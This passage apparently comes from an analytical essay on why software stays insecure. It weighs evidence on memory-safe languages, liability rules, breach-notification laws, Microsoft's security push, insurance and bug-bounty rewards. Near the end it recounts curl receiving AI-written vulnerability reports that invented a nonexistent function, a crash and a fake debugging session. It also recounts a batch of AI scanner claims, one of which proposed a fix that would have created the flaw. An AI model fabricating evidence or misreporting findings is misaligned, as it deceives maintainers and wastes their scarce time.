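| Rewrite old code once to remove 250 flaws, then continue as before | about 940 |
| Write new code with half as many flaws | 625 |
| Write new code with none | 250 |

The single rewrite achieves little in the long run because new flaws soon replace the old ones. It would also cost more than the other policies if the company had to rewrite a quarter of its code. The last policy applies only to code the company was going to write anyway.

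Android's vulnerabilities declined faster than in this example. With a half-life of three years, 223 vulnerabilities would have fallen to about 70 after five years, but the actual number was under 50. That implies a half-life of less than 2.3 years, or less if some new code still contained memory errors. But the Android figures include only discovered vulnerabilities, so changes in how hard people searched may have affected them.

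Safe code may also be cheaper to produce. According to Google figures quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code is about a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. Google's engineers also rolled back Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Google is assessing its own programme, and the teams that adopted Rust may have been unusually skilled. People have also had more time to find flaws in old C code. But if the figures are even roughly right, a company writing new code would want to use a safe language whether or not the law made it liable for flaws.

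### Whether a safe language was available

If safe languages save money, the industry's long reliance on C and C++ needs explaining. Part of the explanation is that Rust did not yet exist. Many earlier safe languages relied on a *garbage collector*, a part of the running program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. The collector uses processor time and may pause the program at awkward moments, which a payroll program can tolerate but the core of an operating system often can't.

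Rust's compiler does most of this work before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when that owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data under strict rules, and the compiler rejects code that might use it after its memory has been freed. These rules came from decades of academic research on programming languages. Rust's first stable version appeared in 2015, so no company could have used it in 1995, however much the company stood to lose from a breach.

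Yet parts of the remedy are much older. Multics, designed for security from the start in the 1960s, had hardly any of the buffer overflows that later troubled C programs, partly because its main language, PL/I, tracked the maximum length of each text string. Even so, an Air Force study concluded that Multics needed restructuring around a verifiable kernel before it could withstand determined attackers. Java, which uses a garbage collector, has been available since the mid-1990s.

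Companies could therefore have written many ordinary applications in a safe language decades ago, and incentives are a fairly good explanation for why they didn't. For operating systems and browsers, the missing knowledge mattered more, though incentives could still have delayed that knowledge. Rust's main early sponsor was Mozilla, which had a browser to protect, and larger companies with the same problem could have paid for similar research sooner.

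Safe languages also leave other kinds of flaws in place. In 2019 Android's 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities were 76% of the total, which implies about 293 vulnerabilities overall and about 70 of other kinds. If there were just under 50 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2024, the same calculation gives a total of about 204, including about 155 of other kinds. On these figures the total fell by only 30%, and the number of other vulnerabilities more than doubled. Researchers may have looked harder for them as memory errors became scarce. The flaw in Markup is one of these other kinds, since a program can leave old data in a file without breaking any rule about memory.

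Rust also does not prevent every memory error. Programmers can turn off some of its protections in marked sections of code, and *Rust in Android* describes a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code that Google caught before release.

### Inherited difficulty and chosen difficulty

Past incentives can explain much of the short-run difficulty of building secure software without explaining the long-run difficulty. Short-run difficulty is what a company faces on the day it becomes liable, with its existing code, customers and staff. Long-run difficulty is what would remain once the whole industry has had time to replace its languages, interfaces and designs.

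The result of the counterfactual test therefore depends on how long the better incentives have been in place. Suppose a company becomes liable for all the damage its flaws cause and immediately starts writing new code in a safe language. If its old memory-safety flaws have a half-life of three years, 79% of them remain after one year, 25% after six years and 6% after twelve. A researcher who measures accurately will conclude after one year that these flaws come mostly from technical difficulty, but after twelve that the company could have avoided nearly all of them.

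The last few per cent of flaws may take longer to disappear than this calculation suggests, because they are likely to be the hardest to find. At a steady half-life of three years, only about 3% of flaws would survive for 15 years and 1% for 20, yet Mozilla found bugs of both ages in Firefox in 2026.

Some long-run difficulty would exist whatever language or platform people chose. Better incentives in the 1980s might have led to smaller kernels and easier proofs, but specifications could still be incomplete and hardware could still behave differently from its description.

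A single company also has little control over how hard its industry makes it to build secure software. Digital spent most of a decade on a secure design while its competitors sold newer computers to the same customers. A purchasing rule that applied to every vendor could have reduced that disadvantage, as an agreement to wait would for the two companies in the example. But the rule would have worked only if government buyers had stopped granting exceptions.

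## What happened when disclosure, liability and company mandates changed incentives

The Orange Book gave vendors a reason to build secure systems, but government buyers could waive its requirements. Other attempts to change incentives were harder to avoid. Courts made banks liable for fraud, legislatures forced companies to disclose breaches, and Microsoft ordered its own programmers to put security first. These changes come closer to the counterfactual test than any list of breaches does, because incentives changed while technical knowledge stayed roughly the same. How much we can learn from each one depends on whose incentives changed, what outcome people measured and what they compared it with.

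### Who pays for card fraud

When a customer denied making a cash-machine withdrawal, US banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson's 1994 survey of cash-machine fraud found that US banks suffered much less fraud than the European banks. According to Anderson, the US banks also spent less on security, but more effectively, while the European banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act.

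Many of the frauds in the survey exploited simple blunders. Some machines printed the customer's full account number on the receipt, so a thief could watch someone type a PIN, pick up the discarded receipt and make a working copy of the card. A bank could stop this by printing fewer digits. Because the remedy was obvious and almost free, this case is some of the best evidence for the incentive explanation. But the survey covered only a few countries, whose banks and criminals also differed, and it doesn't measure how much of the gap came from the burden of proof.

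Card networks also changed liability rules to persuade banks and shops to pay for chip cards and new terminals. A thief can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe but not its chip. Under the new rule, whichever side had not upgraded would pay for fraud a chip would have prevented. The rule took effect in Britain in 2005 and in the United States in 2015.

According to the British card industry's figures, losses on lost and stolen cards fell from about £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on purchases by internet, phone and post, where no terminal reads the chip, rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Thieves also copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that had not yet installed chip terminals. Total losses rose from about £505 million in 2004 to £610 million in 2008, then fell to £365 million by 2010.

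Fraud with stolen cards fell sharply after the change, but total fraud had risen by 2008. Neither figure alone shows whether the change worked, and some of the increase would have happened anyway because people were buying much more online. The new rule and the new technology also arrived together. The rule probably explains why shops upgraded quickly, but the chip itself stopped the stolen-card fraud.

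### Laws that make companies admit breaches

Before 2003 an American company that lost its customers' data could usually keep quiet about it. California then required companies to notify the people affected, and by 2018 every other state had a similar law. Supporters hoped that customers who knew about a breach could protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid embarrassment. Only the effect on companies is relevant to whether incentives explain persistent insecurity.

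*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was the first serious attempt to measure the effect of disclosure laws. It measured identity theft, using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Breach counts would have been misleading because companies in many states began to report breaches only when the law required it, so the number appears to jump whenever a state adopts a law.

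The study covered all 50 states in 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. It used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. This removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between states. The results would still be biased if states passed laws in response to sudden rises in identity theft, but the researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner.

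The researchers estimated that a notification law reduced identity theft by 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The published article put the figure at 6.1%, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). The result is somewhat fragile. An early version of the study, with data only to 2007, found a fall of 2%, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. When the researchers used the number of thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the estimate fell to about 4% and was only marginally significant. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

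The 5.7% fall may understate the laws' effect on identity theft caused by breaches. The researchers measured all reported identity theft, much of which starts with a stolen wallet or letter, although they describe the result as a fall in theft caused by breaches. They cite estimates that up to 30% of thefts with a known cause come from company breaches. If that share is 30% of all thefts and the laws affected only those, thefts caused by breaches fell by about 19%.

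The figures cannot show whether companies improved their security or customers protected themselves, but many customers did little. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. In another survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored the letters telling them of a breach.

Later studies reached different conclusions about whether the laws work. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used a similar method on data from 2005 to 2019 and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. They found less identity theft between 2005 and 2010, in line with the earlier study, but no effect on identity theft over the whole period. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that companies had significantly fewer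 breaches after the laws took effect and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and repair weaknesses in their IT controls.

If a law makes companies report breaches they would once have hidden, the count rises even when security is improving. Romanosky and colleagues tried to avoid this problem, but it affects both studies of breaches. The null result could therefore conceal a real improvement, and the improvement Kim and colleagues found could be larger than it appears.

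Comparisons between states also understate the laws' effect. The laws protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so from 2003 a national retailer had to notify its Californian customers of a breach. It could not easily secure only their records, so any fear of bad publicity would have affected how it protected everyone's. States without laws therefore received some of the benefit, which narrowed the difference between states.

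*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated how each provision of these laws affected reports of identity theft. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of other states where reports had followed a similar path until then. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator and applying the law to encrypted data each reduced reports by about 10%. Basic notification and a right for victims to sue each reduced them by only 3% to 5%. Laws that made companies announce even low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%.

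That last result might mean that people stop reading warnings when they receive too many. Warnings might also prompt more victims to complain, which would raise the number of reports without any increase in crime. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this reporting effect by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, and their estimate held up.

Embarrassment penalizes a company only if customers leave, and they may not. In 2014 thieves took 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home-improvement chain. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined debit-card sales at 302 of its stores over 20 weeks around the announcement. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only where the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, so they compared 188 stores with a Lowe's within three miles to 114 without one. They found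 no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

The sales estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, so the data are consistent with a relative fall of about 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise, at a rise of 1%, with a range from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 7%. The comparison also misses customers who stayed away from both groups of stores. In an earlier study that Hydari and colleagues cite, customers of another retailer spent less through the breached sales channel, though the effect faded.

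Notification laws moved only a small part of the loss onto companies, so even if the laws achieve little, that is not good evidence for the difficulty explanation. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. The counterfactual test requires a company to bear the whole loss, and costs like these fall far short of that.

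### Microsoft's order to put security first

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they could not do both. No new law had made Microsoft liable for its customers' losses, but the worms Code Red and Nimda had embarrassed the company the year before. Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers took security training and reviewed old code. From 2004 it required most products to follow a fixed set of practices, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner, who had managed Digital's cancelled security kernel, helped run the programme.

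A manager whose product failed the final security review could now miss a release date, which gave the people who wrote the code a personal reason to care about security. Because most of the practices, such as listing likely attacks on a design and running tools that look for common mistakes, were already known, the order is a useful test of how much insecurity a capable company can remove when it decides to try.

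By its own count, Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, the first server version after the order, in a similar period after release, a fall of 61%. Microsoft later counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in the first year of Windows XP and 66 in the first year of Windows Vista, a fall of 45%.

Several other things changed at the same time. Windows Server 2003 left many services switched off by default, so a flaw in one of them endangered fewer customers and could receive a lower rating. This made customers safer without necessarily reducing the number of mistakes in the code. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. Microsoft had an interest in showing that the programme worked. But more people were searching for flaws by the time Vista appeared, which should have raised its count. There was no comparison with a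 similar company that lacked such a programme.

Microsoft's software still had many vulnerabilities after Gates's order. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Windows Server 2003 shared with older versions, so the review had missed it. Microsoft kept writing in C and C++, and memory-safety errors were still its main source of vulnerabilities in 2019. The improvement may also not have lasted. In its 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board quoted the order and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from it.

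If the counts are roughly right, changed incentives alone led developers to eliminate about half of the reported flaws using the technical knowledge of the time. That is a large effect, but it fits Anderson's original claim better than the stronger claim that nearly all flaws are easy to prevent.

### Certificates and insurance

Some remedies create bad incentives themselves. Anderson argued that the Common Criteria did so because vendors choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. Under the earlier Orange Book, government evaluators examined products for the departments that would rely on them.

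Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm infected Windows 2000 machines around the world. The certificate covered only certain functions and assumed cooperative users and competent administrators, so Blaster did not prove it false. But a buyer could easily have taken it as assurance about attacks from the internet.

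The chip cards that reduced fraud in British shops relied on similar approvals. In 2008 Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues showed that a criminal could tap the unencrypted data passing between the card and two widely used models of terminal, in one case with a paper clip. Both models had been evaluated for tamper resistance. These cases show that approved products can have serious flaws, but approval may still improve security. Estimating its effect would require comparing attacks on similar products with and without certificates, which is difficult because vendors choose which products to submit.

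Insurance seems more promising, since an insurer pays for breaches and can charge careless customers more. How well this works depends on what the insurer can observe. In the earlier example, a firm that bears its whole $10 million loss spends about $607,000 on security and faces a 7.1% chance of a breach. If it buys full insurance at a fixed premium, it gains nothing from security, so it spends nothing and the chance rises to 50%. If the premium falls by exactly as much as each precaution reduces the expected loss, the firm spends about $607,000 again. If the premium falls by only half as much, perhaps because the insurer can see only some precautions, the firm spends $400,000 and the chance is 10%.

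Even perfectly priced insurance does not correct an externality, because victims outside the firm are not party to the contract. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss will insure only that fifth, and its chance of a breach will still be 15.8%, the same as without insurance.

There is little evidence from real insurance policies on whether insurance improves security. Insurers have traditionally relied on questionnaires, which measure precautions poorly. After heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, many insurers raised prices around 2021 and began to require precautions such as two-factor authentication. That year the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that insurance had so far done little to improve security. Insurers' newer requirements may have helped, but a lower breach rate among insured companies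 would not prove it, because insurers turn away applicants with poor security.

### Paying programmers for secure code

Companies already use bug bounties to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for the people who write the code. Working in 14 teams, 84 computer-science students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria wrote multiplayer Android games, each with a phone app and a server program.

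Eight teams could earn bonus points by reducing the number of problems per line of code that three automatic security scanners found. The other six could earn the same bonus for general code quality. The bonus was worth up to 20 points on top of 200, enough to raise a student's mark by a full grade, and both groups received the scanners' reports. Over the whole course, the median number of security findings per line was 0.05 in the security group and 0.08 in the other, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034).

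The bonus probably does not explain most of this gap, because it was available only in the second and third of the project's three stages, and a clear difference already existed at the end of the first. According to the researchers' statistical model, the security group's server programs had 69% fewer findings than the other group's at that point and 73% fewer at the end of the project, so the gap in counts hardly grew. In the phone apps, the security group went from 45% fewer findings to 38% more, although it had also written more code.

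The bonus depended on improvement from one stage to the next, and by that measure the groups did not differ significantly. On average, findings per line in the security group's server programs rose nearly fivefold from one assessment to the next, compared with 2.7-fold in the other group. The researchers interpret the higher number as a sign of greater effort, but by their own definition it means the code got worse. These averages are very imprecise, and a team that began with almost no findings could easily produce a huge ratio.

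The overall difference also ceased to be significant once the researchers adjusted for project stage and program type. They assigned whole course sections rather than individual teams to each group, and only one of the four instructors taught sections in both groups. The findings were scanner warnings, and nobody checked how many an attacker could exploit. The experiment shows that such a reward is practical to run, but it is very weak evidence that the reward works.

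### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act goes further than notification laws because it regulates the product itself. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers will have to design them securely, release the products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

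The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its main requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. Until the main requirements apply, the Act can penalize a manufacturer for failing to report an exploited flaw but not for selling a badly designed product.

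The Act's effect will be hard to measure even after 2027. Companies will have to report exploited flaws that they would once have kept to themselves, just as notification laws made them disclose breaches. Better search tools, including AI, may also raise the number of known flaws, whatever the Act achieves. The Act applies throughout the EU on the same dates, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters as they did with American states. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world will not help much if manufacturers sell the same improved product everywhere.

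The Act could also repeat a weakness of the Common Criteria. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, and where the law requires an outside assessor, the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor. Market inspectors can check products independently, so the result will depend partly on how many they check.

### Mistaking activity for security

Governments and companies often report their security efforts, such as money spent, staff trained or products certified, because these are easier to count than failed attacks. Such efforts may improve security, but counting them doesn't show whether they did.

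Spending is a particularly poor guide to security. The American banks in Anderson's survey spent less than the European ones and suffered less fraud. In the earlier model, making security ten times harder doubles the spending of a firm that bears its whole loss and triples its chance of a breach. Judged by its budget alone, the firm would seem to have become safer. In a study described by Hydari and colleagues, organisations that invested more in IT security had fewer breaches if they made little use of digital technology, but more if they relied on it heavily. The study suggests that sophisticated attackers treat heavy spending as a sign that there is something worth stealing.

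The same mistake can lead people to underrate a reform that makes companies find or report more flaws. Fraud losses, successful break-ins and the cost of a working attack are better measures, though each can change for reasons unrelated to the reform. A regulator could also hire skilled attackers to test a random sample of products before and after a rule takes effect, which would measure resistance directly without waiting for real attacks.

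None of the fixes in the table has strong evidence behind it. Strong evidence would require a good measure of harm and a comparison group that differed only in its incentives.

| Fix | Outcome and comparison | Strength of evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making banks disprove cash-machine claims | Fraud in the US against three European countries | Moderate | Apparently large, but no reliable figure |
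| Chip-card liability rule | British card losses before and after | Moderate for stolen cards, weak for the total | Stolen-card losses halved by 2008; the total rose, then fell |
| Breach-notification laws | Identity theft and breaches in states with and without laws | Moderate, but studies conflict | Between nothing and about 10% less identity theft |
| Microsoft's 2002 order | Reported flaws in successive versions of Windows | Moderate | 45% to 61% fewer |
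| Common Criteria certificates | Individual failures, with no comparison group | Weak | Unknown |
| Cyber insurance | Insurers' practices, with no sound comparison of breaches | Weak | Unknown |
| Bonuses for student programmers | Scanner findings in 14 teams | Very weak | Median of 0.05 against 0.08 per line, mostly not due to the bonus |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None yet | None | Unknown |

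## Bug bounties and vulnerability markets

A bug bounty changes incentives more directly than a disclosure law does, because the software's owner offers to pay for reports of vulnerabilities and anyone can try to earn the money. If the owner raises the payment and then receives reports of many more serious flaws, some of those flaws had survived only because nobody had been paid enough to look for them.

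### From report to payment

Google runs one of the largest bounty programmes and paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A hunter submits a description of a flaw and steps to reproduce it. A Google security engineer checks the report and judges how much harm the flaw could do. If the engineer accepts the report, Google files a bug with the team responsible for the product, and a panel decides the payment, usually within two or three weeks. The published table lists only maximum rewards, and the panel may pay less if the attack requires unusual conditions or the report is poor.

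Most reports do not reveal a bug. Google also closes a report if its own staff or another outsider found the flaw first, so a hunter can work for weeks and earn nothing. A search with a one in ten chance of earning $30,000 is worth only $3,000 of the hunter's time.

### Brokers and governments as rival buyers

Exploit brokers compete with software companies for some of the same flaws. A company wants a report so that it can fix the flaw, while a broker's customer, such as a government, wants a working exploit and wants the flaw kept secret, because the exploit loses most of its value once a patch is out.

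Wang and colleagues put brokers' offers orders of magnitude above typical bounties, but brokers want far fewer kinds of flaw. Somebody who finds an ordinary website bug usually has no broker to sell it to. Few companies match what brokers offer for the few flaws that governments want badly, such as the iPhone exploits for which one broker advertised millions of dollars. Companies rely partly on hunters who prefer public credit and a clear conscience.

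A bounty can still hurt a broker's business even if it pays less than the broker does. A government that keeps a flaw secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue for five years, loses the use of it when someone else reports it. At RAND's estimated rediscovery rate, such a flaw has about a one in four chance of becoming public within five years. If a bounty draws more bug hunters to a product, that chance rises, and every secret flaw in the product is worth less to a buyer.

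### The price of a flaw as a measure of security

Buyers might also use vulnerability prices to judge which products are secure. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, argued that customers would pay for security if they could measure it. He proposed measuring a system's *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A reliable figure would help with the used-car problem, since a careful vendor could prove that its product was more secure than a careless rival's.

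A vendor can set a lower bound on the cost to break its own product by offering, say, $50,000 for every new vulnerability and fixing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could have found another for less had a reason to do it, so the remaining flaws should cost at least $50,000 to find. The vendor can set an upper bound for a rival's product by buying an exploit for it. If somebody will sell one for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without giving the rival the details it needs to fix the flaw.

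A vendor can avoid overpaying for bug reports by starting with a low reward and raising it over time. A bug hunter who already knows of a flaw can't safely wait for a better price, because someone else may report it first. Ozment, in *Bug Auctions*, treated this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it.

The upper bound is more reliable than the lower one. A sale proves that at least one flaw was available at that price, but a lack of sales may mean only that few skilled people looked. The lower bound also doesn't account for buyers who offer more than the bounty, and it stops applying when programmers add new code. Schechter noted that a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 only if the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. This condition often fails for software because many exploits work on millions of machines.

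### What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The programme had kept its rewards nearly the same since 2013, so the increase was a good opportunity to measure how bug hunters respond to higher rewards.

Wang and colleagues, who had access to Google's internal records, examined reports from January 2023 to December 2024. The treated programme, including a part for cloud products that Google split off in October 2024, received 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people. The comparison group was two programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software. Together they received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 people. The published monthly averages for the treated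 programme add up to about 927 bugs, 3% below the stated total of 957.

The *elasticity of supply* is the percentage change in quantity supplied for each one per cent change in price. Wang and colleagues calculated it for all bugs and for three overlapping groups of valuable bugs, identified by severity (how much harm an attack could do), tier (how sensitive the affected service is) and high merit (a label that reviewers give to exceptional reports).

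| Type of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 and 48.3 | $1,507 and $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 and 4.67 | $5,064 and $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.33 and 3.33 | up about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

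The overall response was weak. An elasticity of 0.21 means that a 10% higher average reward goes with about 2% more bugs. Sridhar and Ng (2021) had earlier found similar elasticities, roughly 0.1 to 0.2, in data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found that the Chrome and Firefox bounties had each paid out a little under $600,000 over three years, about the cost of employing one security engineer for that time. They had no sudden change in rewards to study, so their results are better evidence of whether bounties were good value than of how hunters respond to price.

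The top-tier elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few bugs. The counts and the change in pay in that row of the table are reconstructed from other figures in the paper. Top-tier bugs increased by 3.00 a month, and their share of all bugs rose by 5.9 percentage points, or 628%. These figures are consistent with about six bugs in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it. Three more bugs in the first period would have cut the elasticity to about 4.6. The paper's remark that top-tier and high-merit bugs "doubled after the rewards doubled" matches neither row, since high-merit bugs tripled and top-tier bugs increased tenfold.

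Google also redrew its categories when it raised the rewards. The old public table had no column called Tier 0, the paper's name for the top tier. If reviewers applied that label more readily after July 2024, part of the increase came from relabelling. Tier 2's share of bugs fell by 15 percentage points, while the other tiers' shares rose. Hunters may have moved to better-paid targets, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but relabelling would produce a similar pattern.

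A more general problem is that these elasticities use the average reward Google paid, which depends on what hunters find as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% although the posted rewards stayed about the same. Using the 222% rise in the posted maximum instead gives a top-tier elasticity of about 4.

### What the causal tests establish

After the change, the total number of bugs reported rose by about 13 a month (95% confidence interval 4 to 22), while the comparison programmes showed no significant change. The increase is clear, but it is harder to show that the higher rewards caused it.

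Wang and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity*, which fits one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measures the jump between them. If nothing else changed then, the jump is the effect of the rewards. They estimated a jump of 10 a month for all bugs, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The jump for high-merit bugs was about 4 a month and narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.067), while the result for high-severity bugs was far from significant. Only the top-tier jump, 2.3 a month, was significant (*p* = 0.028).

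They also tested whether the trend became steeper and found no significant change in any group. That makes eight tests, one for a jump and one for a slope in each of the table's four rows. If the rewards had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 34%.

However, these tests could easily miss a real effect. Hunters may need months to find a serious flaw, so their response would not appear as a sudden jump in July. The tests also excluded bugs from special events and grants, which drew some of the best hunters away from ordinary work in late 2024.

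The launch of the separate cloud programme in October further complicates the result, because its publicity alone could have attracted hunters. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but top-tier and high-merit bugs still rose significantly. The higher rewards therefore probably brought Google more high-value reports, but the study does not establish that they increased the total number.

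The extra bugs came from a small group of newcomers who found unusually many flaws, and from experienced hunters who shifted towards top-tier and high-merit bugs. About as many new people joined each month as before. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from Google's other programmes, but some may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

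### What each additional bug cost

Google's monthly payments for high-merit bugs rose from about $7,600 (1.50 × $5,064) before the increase to about $60,800 (4.67 × $13,017) after it. The extra $53,200 brought in 3.17 more bugs a month, so each additional bug cost about $16,800. This is more than the average reward because Google also paid the higher rate for the 1.5 bugs a month it would have received anyway. The same calculation gives about $17,100 for each additional bug of high or critical severity and $11,500 for each additional bug of any kind.

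These figures assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase. If they caused only half of it, each additional high-merit bug cost about $28,500. The calculation also leaves out the time Google's engineers spent on reports. Some of the money may have bought better reports of flaws that hunters would have reported anyway, since report quality counts toward the merit label.

Even $28,500 is little for a large company. A $16,800 report is worth buying if the flaw had more than about a 1 in 3,900 chance of leading to a breach as expensive as the $66 million one at RSA's parent company. Companies can therefore pay to have some serious flaws found cheaply, which supports the incentive explanation for those flaws.

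### More reports, fewer flaws, fewer attacks

Studies of bounties mostly count reports, although bounties are supposed to make users safer. The Google study provides good evidence that valuable reports increased, but it does not measure how many flaws remained in Google's services afterwards.

One hint that such bugs became scarcer is that top-tier and high-merit reports seemed to taper off in late 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find after hunters had reported so many. But other companies raised their rewards in 2025, so some hunters may have left. The researchers also leave open whether Google's engineers would have found many of the same flaws without outside help.

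None of the three studies measured whether attacks became less frequent. A bounty could remove hundreds of flaws that no attacker would have used and miss the one that an attacker would. A company could test this by comparing how often attackers exploit unknown flaws in products with and without a rise in rewards. Such attacks are rare and victims don't always notice them, so the comparison would need many products and several years.

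### curl and the cost of worthless reports

Google can afford engineers to read bounty hunters' reports. By contrast, curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, has a very small team and an estimated 30 billion installations. It started a bug bounty through HackerOne in April 2019. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted almost 600 reports in six years. A security team of seven assessed them, and one report could take several people several days.

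Then people began to submit AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examines one of them. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the AI had invented the debugging session offered as proof.

A bounty makes AI-written reports profitable to send even when they are nearly always wrong. If a report costs its sender $1 and a successful one earns $1,000, sending it is profitable when the chance of success is above 0.1%. If a maintainer needs an hour to reject each bad report, the project could spend almost 1,000 hours for every reward it pays, an externality created by the bounty itself. A $50 deposit, returned only for valid reports, would raise the break-even chance to about 5%, but it would also shut out honest bug hunters with little money.

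Stenberg tried other remedies first. According to LWN, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. It explained in a policy document, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

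### Accurate reports without payment

By April 2026, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all prepared with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate.

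Ending curl's payments probably discouraged some people from sending bad reports, but it may not be the only reason those reports stopped, because AI models also improved during the same months. Curl was already receiving good AI-assisted reports while it still paid for them. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had been found with AI tools, although two of that week's six reports were plainly worthless. The flood of free reports also does not show that hunters ignore money, because searching became much easier just as the payments ended.

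Some of the new reporters have other ways to profit. AISLE (2026), which sells AI security tools, said in a press release that it had found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. It also claimed that in August, when other AI systems had reported nothing further, it submitted 29 findings, 28 of them valid. If so, a vendor following Schechter's rule would have been wrong to take the lack of reports as a sign of security.

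Accurate reports take more work than invented ones, because the maintainers have to understand them. According to the same press release, curl suspended vulnerability reporting for a time in July. From 26 October, the project told people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the main maintainers as overloaded and hoped that outsiders would share the work. He accepted that attackers would get slightly more time to use these flaws. The project could not simply ignore minor flaws, because someone else could have had them entered in the CVE catalogue.

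In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five of them (11%), all of low severity. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports described real problems, though many of these involved combinations of options that no user was likely to try. They judged three not to be bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. By Schechter's measure, curl may still be expensive to break, even though finding a flaw in it now costs almost nothing.

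### What a bounty buys when finding is cheap

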